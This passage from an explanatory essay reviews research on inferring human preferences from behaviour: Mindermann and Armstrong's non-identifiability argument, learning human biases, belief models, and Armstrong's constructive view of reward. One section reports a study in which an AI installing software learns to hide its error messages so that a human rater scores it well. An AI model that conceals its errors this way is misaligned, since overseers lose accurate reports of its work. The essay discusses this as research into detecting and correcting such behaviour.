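The pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, and argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here.

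1. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward gives the person's policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines. The pair we would consider correct is therefore about as simple as its exact opposite.

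These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the correct pair can be written as a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that the operations in the three steps have short programs, as they do in ordinary languages.

Their further claim, that the correct pair is much more complex than the simplest one, is a conjecture. One argument for it is that the correct pair must contain a huge amount of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and between individuals, so a pair that matches somebody's judgements must contain information that isn't in the policy.

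Critics have replied that this shows only that the correct pair is complex, not that a simpler pair would produce the same behaviour. If people act by planning towards goals, the correct pair might be the shortest description of their behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the correct pair. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where one can always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

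This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't refute the third step. We can't decide what somebody wants by checking whether the correct pair or its opposite is shorter, because the answer could depend on whether the language has a shorter command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

Other measures of simplicity aren't obviously better. Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

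They conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes.

In Bayesian methods, the normative assumptions are in the prior probabilities and the choice of possible planners. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates language models' preferences together with the flaws in their decision-making. It assumes a particular planning procedure and starts with separate priors for preferences and flaws. This works unless different combinations of preferences and flaws predict the same choices. In that case the data can't change their relative odds, so prior odds of 99 to 1 will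 still be 99 to 1 after a million observations.

### Learning people's biases from several tasks

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that a Boltzmann model can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. They tried to learn such biases from data, with as few assumptions as possible.

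They used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, and training adjusts it to match a person's behaviour. Their first assumption is that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the sign-reversed pair also uses a single planner in every task. They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions:

- Researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They train the planner on those tasks, then use it to infer the rewards in the others.
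- The person plans fairly well. Researchers first train the planner to imitate perfect planning, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used artificial humans moving around randomly generated grids, each with seven squares that gave a positive or negative reward. Some of these humans planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. There were 12 kinds, counting versions with and without random noise in their choices.

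The first column of figures shows the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over all 12. The other columns cover only the perfect planner without noise, and the last shows how often each method predicted that planner's actions after the walls had moved.

| How the method modelled the planner | Reward, all 12 | Reward, perfect planner | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
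|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Learned from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

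The last two rows show how far prediction and reward inference can come apart. The planner learned from a random start predicted actions best, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. The exact algorithm predicted actions worst and inferred an almost perfect reward. (The paper gives 2.6% for all 12 artificial humans, which is odd enough that the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. A variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn did even worse, at −3.9%.)

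Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner can be better than assuming the wrong one, but that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact algorithm with a network. They measure that loss with the perfect planner, for which the exact algorithm is the right model. Averaged over all 12 planners, the exact algorithm did worse than both of the learned planners that had a further assumption. When the planner was perfect but its choices were noisy, the exact algorithm earned only 8.7%.

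The correct answers are known in these tests, and each of the assumptions is harder to justify when applied to people. Shah told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that it isn't clear what "the same planner" means, because a planner could contain separate instructions for every task. In practice, the method relies on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions.

Researchers also rarely know exactly what somebody wants. Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But two tickets are worth twice as much only to people who weigh probabilities in the standard way, which is itself an assumption about the planner.

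If researchers can learn the planner, people's biases become useful evidence of what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so researchers can't tell from their behaviour which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead assumes that people get better at pursuing what they want. It proves guarantees for some versions of the problem and shows that they are impossible for others. The assumption is reasonable for somebody learning a game, but less so for lasting bad habits. If our sleeper were still switching off the alarm after 20 years, the assumption would suggest that they wanted to sleep.

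### Asking the person or looking inside the brain

Asking the sleeper can't by itself show whether they want to run, because the lookup table already includes the answer to every question anyone could ask, and all the pairs above fit those answers. To treat an answer as true, we have to assume that people know what they want and report it honestly. This is often a good assumption, but people's answers aren't stable enough to settle every case. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

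Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could reveal more than their behaviour does. In Mindermann and Armstrong's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can win only if he holds two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will probably win.

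Alice's action is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, though we would still need to know that the variable called "cards" represented the cards. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

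Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from its state. That guess seems slightly too pessimistic. With a perfect brain model, researchers could find that nothing in the sleeper's head resembles a planner that seeks the worst outcome, which they can't learn from behaviour alone. But they might also find many interacting processes, none of which is clearly "the reward". They would then have to decide which processes an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

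### Modelling what the person believes

Some mistakes come from false beliefs, and these may be easier to identify than mistakes in general. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers an AI that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person rates its work from a log alone. If the person isn't suspicious enough, ordinary training on their ratings teaches the AI to hide errors.

The paper then tests a method that takes the person's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary training had failed, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI has suppressed error messages, so only an average of how much the person values the two outcomes can be inferred from the ratings. Even a correct model of the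 person's beliefs can't recover the separate values.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when ratings do contain enough information. They assume that people judge outcomes by their features. The true value of an outcome is the sum, over its features, of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's rating is the same sum, but it uses the strengths they believe the features have.

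In one of their examples, a child called Alice cares about four features of a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories. She gives a 1 to a story with strengths of 1 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for moral lessons, and a 4 to one with strengths of 3 and 2. If n is how much she likes non-linear storytelling and m is how much she likes moral lessons, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. Her ratings of the other two stories then show that she likes scariness (1) and dislikes rule-breaking (−2).

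Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the true value of every possible outcome. Enough variety in what the person believes they have seen guarantees this. Suppose a reviewer rates several programs but misses the only security flaw in them. The ratings then don't depend on how the reviewer feels about security flaws, so a system could infer that the reviewer likes them. Adding one program whose security flaw the reviewer notices solves the problem, as long as the system knows which flaw they noticed and which they missed.

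Nobody knows a person's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also ask when a different model can be used instead. A model covers the true one if, for everything the person could want under the true model, it can reproduce both the true value of every outcome and all the person's ratings. If the covering model is also complete, any reward that fits the ratings gives the right value for every outcome.

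Suppose a child judges stories by scariness and moral lessons, while the developer's model uses monsters, darkness and moral lessons. If scariness is always monsters plus darkness, both in the stories and in the child's beliefs about them, the developer's model covers the child's, but it may need more data. With the true model, the developer could learn what the child values from a story with only monsters and a story with only a moral lesson. With their own model, they would also need a story with darkness to learn how the child values it.

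Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large AI models, in the hope that people's concepts are combinations of those features. They haven't yet tested this.

Belief models narrow the problem by assuming that people rate correctly given what they believe. This normative assumption is reasonable for a reviewer who overlooks a flaw, but it fails for the impatient runner, who knows all the facts and still switches off the alarm. Ratings also can't show that the belief model itself is right. A reviewer who penalises one flaw but not another may have missed the second, or may not mind flaws of that kind.

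### Is there a true reward to find?

All these methods are meant to discover what a person wants, but that question may have no complete answer. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

Armstrong has argued that it is often a mistake to assume people know their true reward. He sees people as having many partial models of the world, with clear preferences in familiar situations, and thinks their true reward has to be constructed by combining these. Armstrong imagines someone who tells an AI that they want money and confirms it when the AI checks. An AI that assumes people know their true reward would then maximise the person's money. An AI that expects to construct the reward would ask about unusual cases, such as whether the person would want plenty of money if they had nothing to buy and everyone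 despised them.

The constructive view better explains why people's answers change with the wording or order of questions. It also explains why two models of the sleeper could both be incomplete, since the sleeper may never have decided how much running matters to them. But the view still relies on normative assumptions, because somebody has to decide which preferences to start from, which cases to ask about and what to do when the answers conflict, much as anyone who uses idealised behaviour as a standard must decide what to idealise. It also seems wrong to say that every preference still has to be constructed, since a person who types the wrong address into a satnav already wants to go to the right one.

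### Settling for prediction

Researchers could also stop trying to separate wants from mistakes and use the lookup table only to predict people, which would be enough for many purposes. A simulated customer should make the mistakes that customers make, whatever explains them. A practice partner in a cooking game can be built without a theory of what cooks want, because the game's score already defines the goal.

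Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of people can only be used to imitate them. An assistant meant to make better decisions than the person it helps must also know which of that person's behaviours are mistakes it should not copy, so the model of those mistakes is "the main affair".

Economists face a similar choice between models that only summarise behaviour and models that also infer preferences, which Rawat and Rust (2026) compare in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a study of car taxes in Denmark that inferred what buyers wanted, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise revenue, reduce emissions and leave most citizens better off. A lookup table of what every Dane would do under any tax would give the revenue and emissions directly, but it wouldn't show whether people were better off.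 For example, buyers who often choose cars that use a lot of fuel may not mind paying for it, or they may forget to consider it. Whether steering them towards smaller cars would help depends on which explanation is true.

In narrow tasks, a rough assumption about people's mistakes can be good enough. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expected this approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, where people agree much less about what counts as a mistake.
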